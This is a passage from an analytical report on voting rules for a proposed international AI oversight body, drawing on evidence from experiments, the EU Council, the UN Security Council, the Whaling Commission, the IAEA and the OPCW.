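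The players also had equal shares, while a few countries have most of the world's computing power. *Collective choice fosters sustainable resource management in the presence of asymmetric opportunities* found that voting helped even when group members had unequal access to a resource. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, stricter limits were harder to maintain. Each ten-unit cut in the total a group could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points, although voting still did much better than individual choice.

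### From students to governments

Most of these participants were students playing for small sums. Those in Bonn earned an average of €12.99, including €3 for turning up. They also learned the right answer after every round and had 50 rounds to improve. A council that refused to allow a training run might never find out whether the run would have been dangerous, so its members would have much less chance to learn how best to vote under their rule.

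Participants also could not leave the experiments' bargaining games. Two students could divide the money, and the third had to accept getting nothing. An outvoted government could leave or defy the decision, so the experiments probably make majority rule look better than it would be in a body that depends on a few powerful members.

The experimenters usually imposed the voting rule as well, whereas governments negotiate theirs and can refuse to join if they dislike it. Hoffer and Niederjohn gave groups more choice than earlier experiments had, letting them pick any rule from a decision by the leader alone to unanimity. Even in that experiment, participants could make their own decisions, while a diplomat may need approval from ministers, a legislature and the military before accepting an offer.

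These domestic constraints could lengthen negotiations under any rule, and they could make threats to hold out more believable under unanimity. The students reached agreement within minutes. Their behaviour is good evidence that unanimity slows bargaining, but it can't be used to estimate whether an AI council would need an extra week or year.

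## What comparisons across many organisations show

Governments have worked under different voting rules for decades, so researchers can compare how much organisations decide, how quickly, and who controls them. Unlike the experiments with students, these comparisons involve states with real interests at stake. But governments chose the rules themselves, often for reasons that also affect how well they cooperate, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference the rules caused.

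### How common each rule is

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, recorded the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Of these, 44% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 18% weighted voting, according to Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) in *Decision-making in international organizations*. The other nine organisations, about 3%, had not specified a rule when they were founded.

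The "majority" category covers every rule that gives states equal votes and no veto, including supermajorities, so the figures cannot show whether a two-thirds rule works better than a simple majority. Blake and Payton also classify each organisation only by the rule its highest body uses for ordinary policy decisions, so one that takes these decisions by majority but amends its treaty by unanimity counts as a majority organisation.

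The choice of rule depends strongly on what an organisation does. The table shows how much each feature changes the estimated probability of a rule when the other features stay the same.

| Feature of the organisation | Rule it favours | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with international security | Unanimity | +48 points |
| Economic, but not a bank, fund or commodity body | Unanimity | +36 points |
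| Bank or fund | Weighted voting | +76 points |
| Regulates a single commodity, such as oil | Weighted voting | +30 points |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted voting | +8 points |

Organisations with more founding members are also less likely to choose unanimity. If none of the other features applies, the chance is about 50% with five founders, about 25% with fifteen, and almost zero with more than forty, when majority voting becomes nearly certain.

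An AI body with enforcement powers would have features that favour different voting rules. It would deal with security, which favours unanimity. It would need many members, which favours majority voting, and it could not work without the major powers, which favours weighted votes. MIRI's September draft proposes majority voting with no veto, which is not what security organisations usually choose.

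States that expect to be outvoted sometimes get unanimity as a condition of joining. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of aluminium ore producers. The other founders accepted unanimity to secure its membership. A state with a large AI industry could make the same demand of a body whose other members have none.

Whether the members are democracies seems to matter less. Blake and Payton found no significant link between the founders' average level of democracy and the voting rule. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) found a link between members' political systems and organisational design, but only in general-purpose organisations, whereas an AI body would have a specific task.

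Written rules can also differ from practice. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and interpreted the spread of consensus as a move towards greater opacity. A body that never votes leaves no record of which members would have been outvoted, so researchers usually have to rely on the written rules.

### Do organisations with majority voting decide more?

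Sommerer and colleagues counted the decisions that 30 organisations took each year from 1980 to 2011. They chose the organisations, half global and half regional, by stratified random sampling. Because the European Union takes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, they compared each organisation's output with its own past. Their long-term index equals 1 when a year's output matches the average of all earlier years.

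The scale measures how far each organisation had given up national vetoes, from unanimity or consensus at the bottom to simple majority at the top. Moving from the lowest quarter of organisations (0.12) to the highest quarter (0.37) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index, which is logarithmic. For comparison, the EU's index rose by 0.04 after the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in 2009, which represented about 120 more decisions a year.

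The estimate is somewhat fragile. It is statistically significant only if the model adjusts for both fixed differences between organisations and events that affected all of them in a given year. There was also no general effect on short-term output.

The gain from majority voting seems to depend on how open the organisation is to scientists, companies and campaign groups. The published coefficients imply that the same move towards majority voting raises the index by about 0.22 where these outsiders have a lot of access, but by only 0.06 where they have little. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that outsiders bring information and resources that a single state with a veto can waste. An AI council that worked mostly with secret intelligence might therefore gain less than average from majority voting.

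Organisations that gave independent staff more authority tended to have lower output, contrary to what the researchers expected, except where outsiders had a great deal of access. They suggest this may be because governments spend time supervising the staff. The powerful technical bodies in both MIRI drafts could lower output in the same way, although preventing a dangerous training run might matter more than producing many resolutions.

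The main weakness of counting decisions is that an organisation could pass more resolutions because it had split one decision into several or started avoiding difficult subjects. Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge that more decisions do not always mean better performance, but they consider growth in the number of decisions a reasonable sign that an organisation is working smoothly.

Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed people who work at international organisations. According to Forethought's summary, respondents thought that organisations with consensus rules were worse at solving problems. They rated organisations more highly if membership was regional, the secretariat was autonomous and diplomats discussed the merits of proposals. The survey measures opinions, and staff frustrated by slow meetings may underrate what consensus achieves, such as keeping a reluctant government involved.

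Researchers disagree about how much formal rules matter. Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, argues that organisations perform better when governments cannot use them to pursue national interests. In Lall's account, this independence depends on alliances with actors above and below the state and on how technical the work is, and no founding treaty can guarantee it. The evidence comes from governments' evaluations of organisations, a staff survey and a comparison of food agencies. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since an organisation can take many decisions and still fail to achieve its goals.

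### How quickly the EU Council decides

The EU offers a closer comparison because the same governments use two rules in the same institution. Ministers from the member states vote in the Council on laws proposed by the European Commission. Some subjects require unanimity and others a "qualified majority", which is a supermajority. The Council of the EU's *Voting system* gives the threshold for a qualified majority as at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention does not block a decision that requires unanimity, so the EU's unanimity rule is slightly weaker than one under which every member must vote yes.

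Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, followed 5,183 proposals for binding laws from 1984 to 1994. The median time to a decision was 156 days. After allowing for the subject, the type of law and the year, they estimated that proposals requiring unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long as those under majority rules.

In the unadjusted data, proposals under majority rules were much more likely to pass on any given day during the first 300 days. After that, the chances were about the same under both rules. A majority rule may therefore speed up fairly easy decisions without helping much with the hardest ones.

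Giving the European Parliament a formal role also made proposals take almost four times as long. An AI treaty that replaced unanimity with majority voting could lose most of the time saved if a second body had to approve each decision.

The EU's 1987 treaty reform made both changes at once, which led to a dispute about its overall effect. Golub (*In the Shadow of the Vote*, 1999) studied 1,262 proposed directives, laws that tell member states what to achieve but let them choose how. Golub argued that the reforms of 1987 and 1992 had made lawmaking harder. The median time to adopt a directive had already fallen from 1,177 days for proposals made in 1974 to 236 days for those made in 1978.

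Golub also criticised an early version of Schulz and König's work for mixing directives with routine measures, such as annual farm prices, and for not accounting for treaty changes that altered the rules for proposals already before the Council. In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007), Golub called the conclusions of four studies unreliable because of their statistical methods, but still found that majority voting had sped up the most important types of law. König (2007) examined all proposals made between 1984 and 1999 and reached a similar conclusion about majority voting, although lawmaking as a whole was slowing down. Häge (2012) says existing studies agree on the effect of majority voting.

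A more recent study, Kaveshnikov and Domanov's *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union* (2022), examined 1,124 directives from 1990 to 2019 and found instead that the voting rule made no difference to the speed of lawmaking after 2004. The arrival of ten new members that year did not significantly slow lawmaking either. A 2007 agreement on how the Council and Parliament should work together sped up lawmaking more than most treaty reforms did.

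However, their sample contains only directives that the EU adopted. If a government vetoes a proposal and the Commission gives up on it, the proposal never enters the data, so unanimity can look faster than it is. Schulz and König gave a similar reason for distrusting an earlier study that found no effect. Their own method counts a proposal still waiting after 600 days as evidence of slowness, even though nobody knows when it will pass. The newer result may still be right about the laws that pass, perhaps because ministers now look for broad agreement under either rule.

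### Do strict rules cause slow decisions?

States tend to choose strict voting rules where they already distrust each other, and that distrust would slow them down under any rule (a selection problem). The EU requires unanimity on subjects its members consider sensitive, so a tax law may take longer than a farm regulation because governments disagree more about tax.

A simple comparison of voting rules can mislead when trust among members also differs between organisations. In an invented example, a decision takes six months among states that trust each other and eighteen months among states that do not, whatever the voting rule. If members trust each other in 80% of organisations that use majority voting but only 20% of those that require unanimity, the average decision takes 8.4 months in the first group and 15.6 months in the second. Unanimity then appears to almost double decision time,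 although the voting rule has no effect in this example.

Schulz and König reduce this problem by allowing for the subject of each proposal, but their categories are broad, and proposals within a category can differ greatly. Sommerer and colleagues compare each organisation with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences in trust but not of changes in trust over time. Governments may give up their vetoes just when they have agreed to do more together, in which case output would have risen anyway.

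Selection can also hide the advantages of majority voting. Large organisations usually choose it because they expect a veto to paralyse them, and their members tend to have more varied interests. If such an organisation decides as quickly as a small one that uses unanimity, the voting rule may be helping a lot.

These comparisons also leave out organisations that were never created. Some states would join a body only if they had a veto, so a treaty with majority voting might have failed before there was any data to compare. The comparisons can show how fast existing organisations work under each voting rule, but not how many would exist under a different rule. For an AI treaty that depends on the United States and China, whether the body would form at all may matter more than how fast it would work.

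The evidence that unanimity slows decisions is still fairly strong, because laboratory experiments in which the experimenters assigned the voting rules found the same effect. The size of the effect is much less certain, and applying the EU's factor of 4.8 to a body whose members are military rivals would be a mistake.

### Buying votes

Capture is easier to study in one respect, because the UN Security Council's ten elected members each serve for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. Researchers can therefore compare the aid a country receives before, during and after its term, when little else about it has changed.

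Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59% while it was on the Council, and its aid from the UN rose by 8%. The increase was larger in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote was worth more, and aid fell again when the country left. The rise in UN aid came mainly through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

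Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found a similar pattern at the World Bank in *Development aid and international politics* (2009), using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. Elected members of the Council received more World Bank projects, but their loans were no larger. In a companion study of the IMF, elected members were more likely to receive a loan programme, and there was some evidence that they faced fewer conditions.

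The timing of the extra aid is hard to explain by poverty or long-standing friendship, but it does not prove that the money changed any votes. Donors may reward governments that would have supported them anyway, and a country on the Council has more opportunities to ask for help. Still, donors would have little reason to pay more in important years if they thought the votes did not matter.

The cost of buying a decision depends on the voting threshold. Suppose a donor sits on a fifteen-member council and the other members' votes are for sale. In the middle column, the donor and four allies already support a proposal, and in the last column, the donor is the only opponent. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

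| Votes needed | Votes to buy to pass a proposal | Votes to buy to block a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 of 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 of 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 of 15 | 10 | None |

A higher threshold thus makes it harder for an outsider to push decisions through a council but easier to block them. A government or company with a large AI business would probably want to stop new limits more often than to pass them. The ten elected members of the Council in MIRI's September draft would serve two-year terms, as the Security Council's elected members do, so the Security Council studies are a direct warning about how outsiders might treat them.

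Weighted voting is another, more open route to control. *The global democratic deficit* (2026), a working paper on who pays for international organisations and who benefits, concludes that where votes depend on financial contributions, large economies can also steer money towards their preferred partners. It finds no such pattern in more equal institutions such as the UN, which is slightly at odds with the earlier result on UNICEF.

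### The Whaling Commission

A state can also gain votes by bringing new members into an organisation. Supporters and opponents of whaling both did this in the International Whaling Commission, set up under a 1946 treaty. Any government can join, even if its country has never hunted whales, and each member has one vote. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, but changing the catch limits requires three-quarters.

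Whaling countries dominated the International Whaling Commission in its early decades, and its three-quarters rule helped them by letting a small group block stricter limits. Opponents of whaling then encouraged other states to join. Membership grew from fewer than twenty in the mid-1970s to almost forty in 1982, when Seychelles, a member for only three years, proposed setting all commercial catch limits to zero. The moratorium passed by 25 votes to seven, with five abstentions. It needed 24 of the 32 votes cast and would have failed if two of the abstaining states had voted against it.

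From the 1990s, recruitment of new members to the International Whaling Commission favoured Japan. Caribbean, Pacific and West African states joined and voted with it, and some existing members that had voted for the moratorium on commercial whaling, such as St Lucia and Antigua and Barbuda, changed sides. Atherton Martin, a minister in Dominica, resigned in 2000 over his government's decision to vote with Japan against a whale sanctuary. Opponents of whaling also recruited members, mainly in Europe. Both sides' recruits included landlocked states, with Mali and Mongolia supporting Japan and Slovakia and the Czech Republic opposing whaling.

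Critics accused Japan of buying these votes with aid, which its government denied. *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization* (Strand and Tuman, 2012) found that Japanese aid was associated with voting on Japan's side. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Security Council, because governments decide when to join the Whaling Commission, and a small state that depends on fishing might both need Japanese aid and sincerely agree with Japan about using marine resources.

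At a 2006 meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, the International Whaling Commission declared by 33 votes to 32 that the moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Under a simple majority rule, 33 votes would have been enough to lift the moratorium, but lifting it required 49 of the 65 votes, so the declaration had no legal effect. If the 32 opponents had stayed firm, the whaling side would have needed 96 votes, 63 more than it had.

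The three-quarters rule therefore protected the moratorium against recruited votes, just as it had once protected whaling. The moratorium had itself passed with the help of new members. A supermajority requirement favours whatever rule is already in force, however that rule was adopted.

It also made the limit very hard to revise. The 1982 decision required the Commission to review the evidence by 1990 and consider new catch limits. In 1994 the Commission accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, but its members never agreed on the conditions for using it. Conservationists also fell short in 2018, when a proposed sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed with 39 votes in favour and 25 against.

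States that could not overturn the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling found ways around it. The treaty lets a government opt out of a new limit by objecting in time, and Norway used this right to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure but continued hunting under research permits, which each government can issue without the others' approval. In 2018 Japan proposed new catch limits and a move towards simple-majority voting on them, lost by 41 votes to 27, and announced that it would leave. It resumed commercial whaling in 2019.

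A compute threshold would face the same pressures. Under MIRI's September draft, eight recruited or paid votes could loosen the treaty's central limit once the secretariat had proposed the change. Requiring twelve votes for any change would prevent that, but four members could then block a cut made necessary by better training methods. The drafters could instead require eight votes to lower the threshold and twelve to raise it. Governments with large AI developers would probably object, because eight votes could impose a limit on them that would take twelve to reverse, and they might leave, as Japan did.

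## Inspection agencies: the IAEA and the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a new UN commission with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. Baruch made it a condition that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." A great power that broke the agreement would lose its usual right to block its own punishment in the Security Council.

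The Soviet Union refused. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted governments to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls later, with the veto intact. The United States, the only country with the bomb, proposed to keep its bombs until the controls were working. It could also count on a majority in most UN bodies at the time, so Soviet leaders had good reason to expect to be outvoted in the new authority.

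The veto was probably not the main cause of the failure. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the American plan, thought the clause on punishment added nothing and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject the treaty.

The commission consisted of the Security Council's eleven members and Canada. At the end of 1946 it backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed it in 1948. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes six years of almost fruitless debate, much of it about how much access inspectors should have. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

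### How the IAEA's Board votes

The Board of Governors of the IAEA, founded in 1957, can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. No Board member can veto that finding. But the Board can do little to punish the state beyond cutting off the agency's own help. It has to turn to the Security Council for sanctions, and any permanent member can veto them there. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto from both the finding and the punishment.

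Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. Most decisions, including a finding of non-compliance, need a majority of those present and voting. Decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority, and the Board can decide by simple majority that other matters need two-thirds as well. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* also require two-thirds to appoint the Director General or change the rules themselves. Abstentions do not count as votes, and a tie defeats a proposal.

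The Board also needs a two-thirds majority to reconsider a proposal within four months of adopting or rejecting it. An AI council could use a similar rule to make it harder for a developer to win approval for a rejected training run by repeatedly resubmitting it.

Thirteen of the seats go to states that the outgoing Board designates each year. Ten of these are for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", so in practice the leading nuclear states always have a seat. The other three designated seats go to the most advanced member in each region that has none of those ten. The General Conference, where all member states sit, elects the other 22 members for two-year terms according to regional quotas, and they cannot stand for immediate re-election.

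An AI body could copy this method to guarantee seats for the United States and China without giving either a veto. But the criterion would be hard to apply to states ranked below them. In 1988, according to Mayhew, a working group of the IAEA Board tested six formulas for allocating seats and concluded that no single factor would produce an ideal Board. States with little nuclear industry have objected to the method from the beginning. India warned in 1956 that a few industrially advanced countries would dominate the Board and create a colonial situation.

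The allocation of seats has also been very hard to change. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 members, but it takes effect only if two-thirds of all member states ratify it. As more states have joined the agency, the number required has risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, when only 68 had ratified. Recently about one state a year has ratified, and at that rate the remaining 52 ratifications would take half a century even if no more states joined. The amendment also requires the General Conference to approve, by a 90% majority, a list that assigns every member to a region.

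Some IAEA members cannot stand for election to the Board because no regional group has admitted them. Kazakhstan sought admission for more than thirty years before the Far East group accepted it after the 2025 General Conference, under a procedure that any objection could have stopped. Twelve states are still outside every group. A one-state-one-vote rule on the Board does not help them because they cannot be elected to it.

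### Why the Board prefers not to vote

The IAEA Board of Governors adopts most of its decisions by consensus, a practice diplomats call the "spirit of Vienna." Consensus helps inspectors, who depend on governments to let them in, because a government finds it harder to dismiss a demand that its allies have accepted. A united Board is also more likely to get support from the Security Council.

A divided vote gives the accused state an argument. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Iran's mission complained that the resolution was "nonconsensually adopted" (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). An Iranian spokesman said that about a third of the Board had opposed the text or withheld support (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). His figure is correct, since 12 of the 35 members did not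 vote yes.

Seeking consensus weakened the Board's early response to Iran's secret enrichment programme. From 2003 until August 2005 the Board adopted every resolution on Iran without a vote. In these resolutions it criticised Iran's breaches but avoided a formal finding of non-compliance, which would have obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council. It made that finding only when Western governments were prepared to call a vote.

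### Fourteen votes on Iran

The table lists the Board's votes on Iran since then. The last column shows whether each resolution would have passed if it had needed two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes.

| Date | For, against, abstaining | Main decision | 24 votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | Found Iran in non-compliance | No |
| February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Yes |
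| November 2009 | 25, 3, 6 | Criticised a secret enrichment plant | Yes |
| November 2011 | 32, 2, 1 | Expressed concern about possible weapons work | Yes |
| September 2012 | 31, 1, 3 | Repeated its demands for cooperation | Yes |
| June 2020 | 25, 2, 7 | Called for access to two sites | Yes |
| June 2022 | 30, 2, 3 | Called for answers about uranium traces | Yes |
| November 2022 | 26, 2, 5 | Called those answers essential and urgent | Yes |
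| June 2024 | 20, 2, 12 | Repeated its demands for cooperation | No |
| November 2024 | 19, 3, 12 | Asked for a full report on Iran | No |
| June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance again | No |
| November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Demanded an account of Iran's uranium | No |
| June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Demanded access and information | No |
| September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council again | No |

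All fourteen resolutions passed easily under the actual rule and would also have passed if the Board had needed two-thirds of the votes cast. Seven of them, including both findings of non-compliance, would have failed if it had needed two-thirds of all members. The September 2026 referral would have fallen one vote short.

The June 2025 vote shows the difference most clearly. Nineteen members voted in favour, 11 abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Saudi Gazette adds that two members did not vote.

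| Rule | Votes needed | Result in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting | 12 of 22 | Passes with 7 to spare |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 15 of 22 | Passes with 4 to spare |
| Two-thirds of all members | 24 of 35 | Fails by 5 |

Governments might have voted differently under a different rule. In June 2025, abstaining did not affect the outcome, because the resolution would have passed by 19 votes to 16 even if every other member of the Board had voted no. If the Board had needed two-thirds of the votes cast, seven of the abstaining states could have defeated the resolution by voting no, and both sides would have lobbied the abstainers much harder.

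Under MIRI's September draft, six of fifteen members could block a decision by staying away, and the IAEA Board's record helps to show whether members would do so. The Board's quorum is also 24, so the members that did not vote yes in the seven votes marked "No" above could have ended the meeting by leaving, but they never did. Most of them presumably wanted to avoid taking sides, and a walkout would have meant siding openly with Iran. A boycott may be more likely when a decision threatens the members' own industries.

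Some of the Board's decisions have had the support of less than half its members. In June 2011 it found Syria in non-compliance over a suspected reactor by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. The 17 votes were 74% of those cast for or against, but one short of a majority of all 35 members.

### What happened after the votes

The 2006 referral had the greatest effect on the Security Council. Russia and China, which had abstained in 2005, voted for it. Iran reacted within days by ending its voluntary use of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency, and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

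Later resolutions had mixed results. After the November 2009 vote, Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants. All five permanent members of the Security Council supported the 2011 and 2012 resolutions, but agency staff did not get into Parchin, a military site they had asked to visit, until 2015. The June 2020 resolution was more successful, since Iran agreed two months later to let inspectors into both sites named in it. Iran responded to the June 2022 resolution by removing 27 of the agency's cameras, and that November it began enriching uranium to 60% purity, close to weapons grade, at a second plant.

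Some of these reactions might have happened without the votes, so they do not show that voting makes inspections harder. The United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran was already reducing its cooperation, and Western governments tended to propose resolutions when relations were getting worse. At most, the record shows that a clear majority on the Board could not make Iran open its sites.

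In June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It later allowed inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. In November 2025, after the Board demanded an account of Iran's enriched uranium, Iran declared an end to the arrangement for resuming inspections it had made with the agency in Cairo two months earlier.

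The Board tried again in June 2026. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear* (2026) reported 21 votes in favour, with one member unable to vote because it had not paid its contributions. In the resolution (IAEA, 2026), the Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance over the previous twelve months. It left a referral to the Security Council for later and made it on 9 September, fifteen months after its finding of non-compliance.

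By then the Security Council was divided. Russia and China had voted against the referral, and both can veto new sanctions. For this reason, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, although the Council discussed the matter on 27 October. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant.

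The 2006 and 2026 referrals passed by similar margins, with 27 and 23 votes, but Russia and China supported the first and opposed the second. For enforcement, the votes of a few powerful states mattered more than the size of the majority.

### A sanctions rule that the veto could not stop

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusual way around the Security Council veto. It suspended UN sanctions on Iran, but any of the other parties could complain that Iran was in serious breach. The sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. The United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their own vetoes.

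France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions suspended received only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China do not accept that the procedure was valid.

A year later the ordinary default applied, under which a mandate ends unless the Security Council renews it. The United States proposed extending the mandate of a panel of experts that helps to monitor the revived sanctions beyond its expiry on 26 September 2026. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The two governments were thus able to remove the monitors, although they had failed to keep sanctions off Iran a year earlier, when inaction restored them.

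An AI treaty could use snapback for penalties, such as cutting off a state's supply of chips. This might work against a third country, but the United States and China would be unlikely to accept it for themselves. Iran accepted it in return for relief from sanctions already in force, and neither of the leading AI powers faces that pressure. The dispute over the panel also shows that a state can contest whether the automatic penalty was triggered properly and then refuse to apply it.

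### Electing a Director General

The IAEA's two-thirds rule caused a deadlock in 2009, when the Board was choosing a successor to Director General Mohamed ElBaradei. The two candidates in March were Yukiya Amano of Japan, whom most Western states supported, and Abdul Minty of South Africa, who had more support among developing countries. Amano led in each of several ballots over two days but fell one vote short of two-thirds. The Board reopened nominations, and three more candidates entered.

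The Board met again on 2 July. The new candidates dropped out during the ballots, which left Amano and Minty in much the same position as before. In a final vote on Amano alone, 23 members voted yes, 11 voted no and one abstained. The abstention did not count as a vote cast, so Amano needed two-thirds of 34 votes, or 22.67, and 23 were enough. If the abstaining member had voted no, he would have needed 24 of 35 votes and lost.

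A simple majority would have elected Amano in March. The higher threshold delayed his election by about three months without bringing the two camps closer together, since he won through one state's abstention. The delay did little harm because ElBaradei's term lasted until the end of November. The agency also avoided a gap in leadership when Amano died in office in July 2019, because the Board appointed an acting head and then elected Rafael Grossi that October. MIRI's November draft provides for neither an early start to the election nor an acting head.

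### Two ways to start an inspection

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection of a site that a state has not declared, and the Board can declare by simple majority that access is essential and urgent. According to an IAEA resolution (2025), the Board told Iran five times between June 2020 and November 2024 that meeting its obligations was essential and urgent. The Board backed a request for a special inspection in North Korea without taking a vote, but North Korea refused the inspection in 1993 and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

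Two later treaties set stricter deadlines for deciding on inspections, but differ on what happens without a vote. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member state can request a challenge inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all Council members, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Under Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members of that treaty's Executive Council vote for it, and the Council must decide within 96 hours.

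| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to start it |
| Blocking minority | 11 can keep the council from stopping it | 22 can keep the council from starting it |
| An abstention helps | The accuser | The accused |
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |

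The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the test-ban treaty, also excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote on whether to block an inspection. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote but blocking still takes 31 votes, so the inspection proceeds if nine members don't oppose it.

If every member voted by tossing a coin, as Coleman's measure assumes, a challenge inspection would go ahead more than 99.9% of the time and a test-ban inspection about 13% of the time. The IAEA's votes on Iran give a more realistic comparison. If the IAEA Board had needed yes votes from about 59% of its members, the share the test-ban treaty requires for an inspection, it would have rejected four of the fourteen resolutions. Opponents never made up more than 9% of the Board, far below the 75% needed to stop a challenge inspection.

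The threshold of 30 votes to start an inspection was a compromise. In the final months of the test-ban negotiations, the United States wanted a simple majority, or 26 of the 51 members, while China wanted two-thirds, or 34. Once an inspection is under way, the inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and they continue unless a majority of all members votes to end the inspection. Drilling for radioactive samples, the most intrusive step, needs a separate majority vote in favour.

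Neither rule has had a real test. No state has requested a challenge inspection, although governments have accused each other of keeping secret chemical weapons programmes. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and it risks retaliation against its own sites, or embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The inspected state can also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, and may cover sensitive equipment. A voting rule that favours inspection does not help if no state is willing to request one. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but there is no good way to measure this.

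The test-ban treaty is not in force, so its Executive Council does not exist. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each of the 44 therefore has a veto over the treaty's entry into force. An AI treaty that required ratification by every country with large data centres could be blocked in the same way.

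### The OPCW's vote on who was to blame

The OPCW has much more experience of voting on investigations into past attacks. During the Syrian civil war, its fact-finding mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN body named those responsible, including the Syrian government, until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017.

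The United Kingdom and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where no state has a veto. The Conference seeks consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. In June 2018 it voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the power to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. It would have failed if it had needed two-thirds of all 193 OPCW members (129 votes).

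Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the new power went beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention. This was partly an argument about voting rules, because amending the Convention's main articles requires that no member vote against the change. Treating the new power as an amendment would therefore have given Russia a veto. The majority treated it as a way to carry out the existing treaty. MIRI's September draft could lead to the same dispute over what counts as an amendment.

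In its first findings, in 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in the OPCW. The organisation had never done this to a member before.

Russia also charged that the 2018 vote had split the OPCW, and a Russian minister compared the organisation to the sinking Titanic. Some evidence supports the claim of a split. At the next regular Conference, the budget went to a vote and passed by 99 to 27, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to have experts review the new power failed by 82 to 30. Members had previously settled most such business by consensus. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council.

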